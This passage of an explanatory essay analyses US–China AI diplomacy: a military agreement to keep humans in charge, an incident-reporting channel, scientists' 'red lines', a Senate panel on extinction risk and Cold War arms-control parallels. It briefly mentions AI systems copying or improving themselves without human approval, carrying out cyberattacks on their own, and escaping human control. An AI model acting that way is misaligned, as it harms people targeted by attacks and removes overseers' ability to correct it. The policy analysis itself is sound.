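TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would apply the agreement or check compliance. Checking would be especially hard because an inspector could see that a drone was able to wait for human approval, but not whether it would do so in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies. He fears that commanders under pressure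 will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear rules reserve certain decisions for people.

A commander who has ten seconds to approve each recommendation takes part in every decision but controls very few of them. The American armed forces want speed too. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Such a command could comply with the loosest of Bessent's three versions without changing much.

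Bessent insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. He also told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. The Hugging Face attack showed that this is wrong. US officials who believe it may mistake an American company's accident for Chinese aggression when they use an incident channel.

Trump spoke more favorably about regulation after the meeting than before it. He announced "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he said he would oppose rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Compulsory accident reporting could meet that condition, but a ban on AGI almost certainly couldn't.

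The presidents are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Bessent called this number of meetings unprecedented. Frequent meetings give officials deadlines, though subjects other than AI also take up time. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the two governments still have to settle their tariff cuts.

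George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects the United States and China to choose easier subjects first. Trade in farm goods is simpler than AI or chips, and early results could build trust, he says in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). For AI, an easy next step would be to announce who runs the incident channel and what they must report.

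### Scientists' dialogues

Scientists from both countries have agreed on far more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety first brought senior Chinese and Western researchers together in Britain in October 2023, shortly before Biden met Xi at Woodside. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao endorsed a set of "red lines". They said no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own.

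Two months later, officials in Geneva could not agree that runaway AI was worth discussing. Unlike the officials, the scientists did not have to protect a lead in chips or explain a concession to voters. They also had no power to enforce their red lines, and companies have since built models that can carry out much of a cyberattack on their own.

In the first half of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a similar discussion in public with Tegmark, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and two Chinese scholars, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Zeng heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, so he is closer to Chinese policy than most academics. Sanders complained that the Senate had never seriously discussed the danger of extinction, according to FindTube's *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*.

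The panel mostly agreed about the danger. Tegmark thought that unregulated development carried much more than a 20% risk of ending civilisation, and Krueger put the risk above 50% if governments did nothing. Zeng, who had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, said nobody had a practical way to keep a superintelligence safe. Sanders had invited people who were already worried, so their agreement is weak evidence of what scientists in general think. But it shows that an American politician can find respected Chinese experts who share Tegmark's fear and will say so in public.

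Zeng was less hopeful than Tegmark about mathematical proofs of safety. He cited Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who showed that some mathematical questions have no general method of solution, and concluded that nobody may ever be able to prove an AI completely safe. But Turing's result only rules out a method that works for every possible program, and engineers can still prove things about particular programs designed to make such proofs possible. If Zeng is right, a treaty moratorium that lasted until someone proved AGI safe might never end.

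Xue said international efforts were fragmented and not effective enough because the risks are uncertain, the technology changes faster than the rules, and geopolitics makes it very hard for the main AI countries to design safeguards together. Better science could help with the uncertainty, but the other two problems require governments to act.

Scientists have influenced arms control before, usually by solving a technical problem. In 1957 Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project, helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed instruments to detect underground nuclear tests, and Soviet negotiators took up the idea. The governments still couldn't agree on the number of inspections, so the treaty they signed in 1963 didn't ban underground tests. Scientists who want to limit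 AI might accomplish more by jointly testing equipment for monitoring data centres than by issuing another warning.

### Tegmark's forecast after two years

Tegmark expected each government to restrain its own AI companies first, and then both to press other countries for a moratorium. He was right that self-interest would lead both governments to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Xi has called for human control at each of the last two summits, and Trump returned from Shenzhen talking about guardrails.

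When the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, the United States had no binding national rules on dangerous AI. Tegmark had expected events to happen in a different order. The incident channel still needs domestic rules to work well, because a government can't report accidents that companies hide from it. Requiring companies to report accidents would be much weaker than Tegmark's safety standards, but it would give regulators evidence for stricter rules.

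So far neither country has had to give up anything it badly wanted. The United States had already rejected automated nuclear launches, an incident channel requires little of either side, and the military agreement is vague enough for both armed forces to continue as planned. These agreements are therefore no evidence of how either government would respond to a request to halt a valuable project. China's refusal in September to slow down and Trump's promise to stay ahead are better evidence.

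Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for more. Cold War history offers some support for this. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. In September 1971 they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and the following May they signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles. But in both cases they were already negotiating the larger treaty when they made the smaller agreement. Washington and Beijing have announced no negotiations on limiting AI development.
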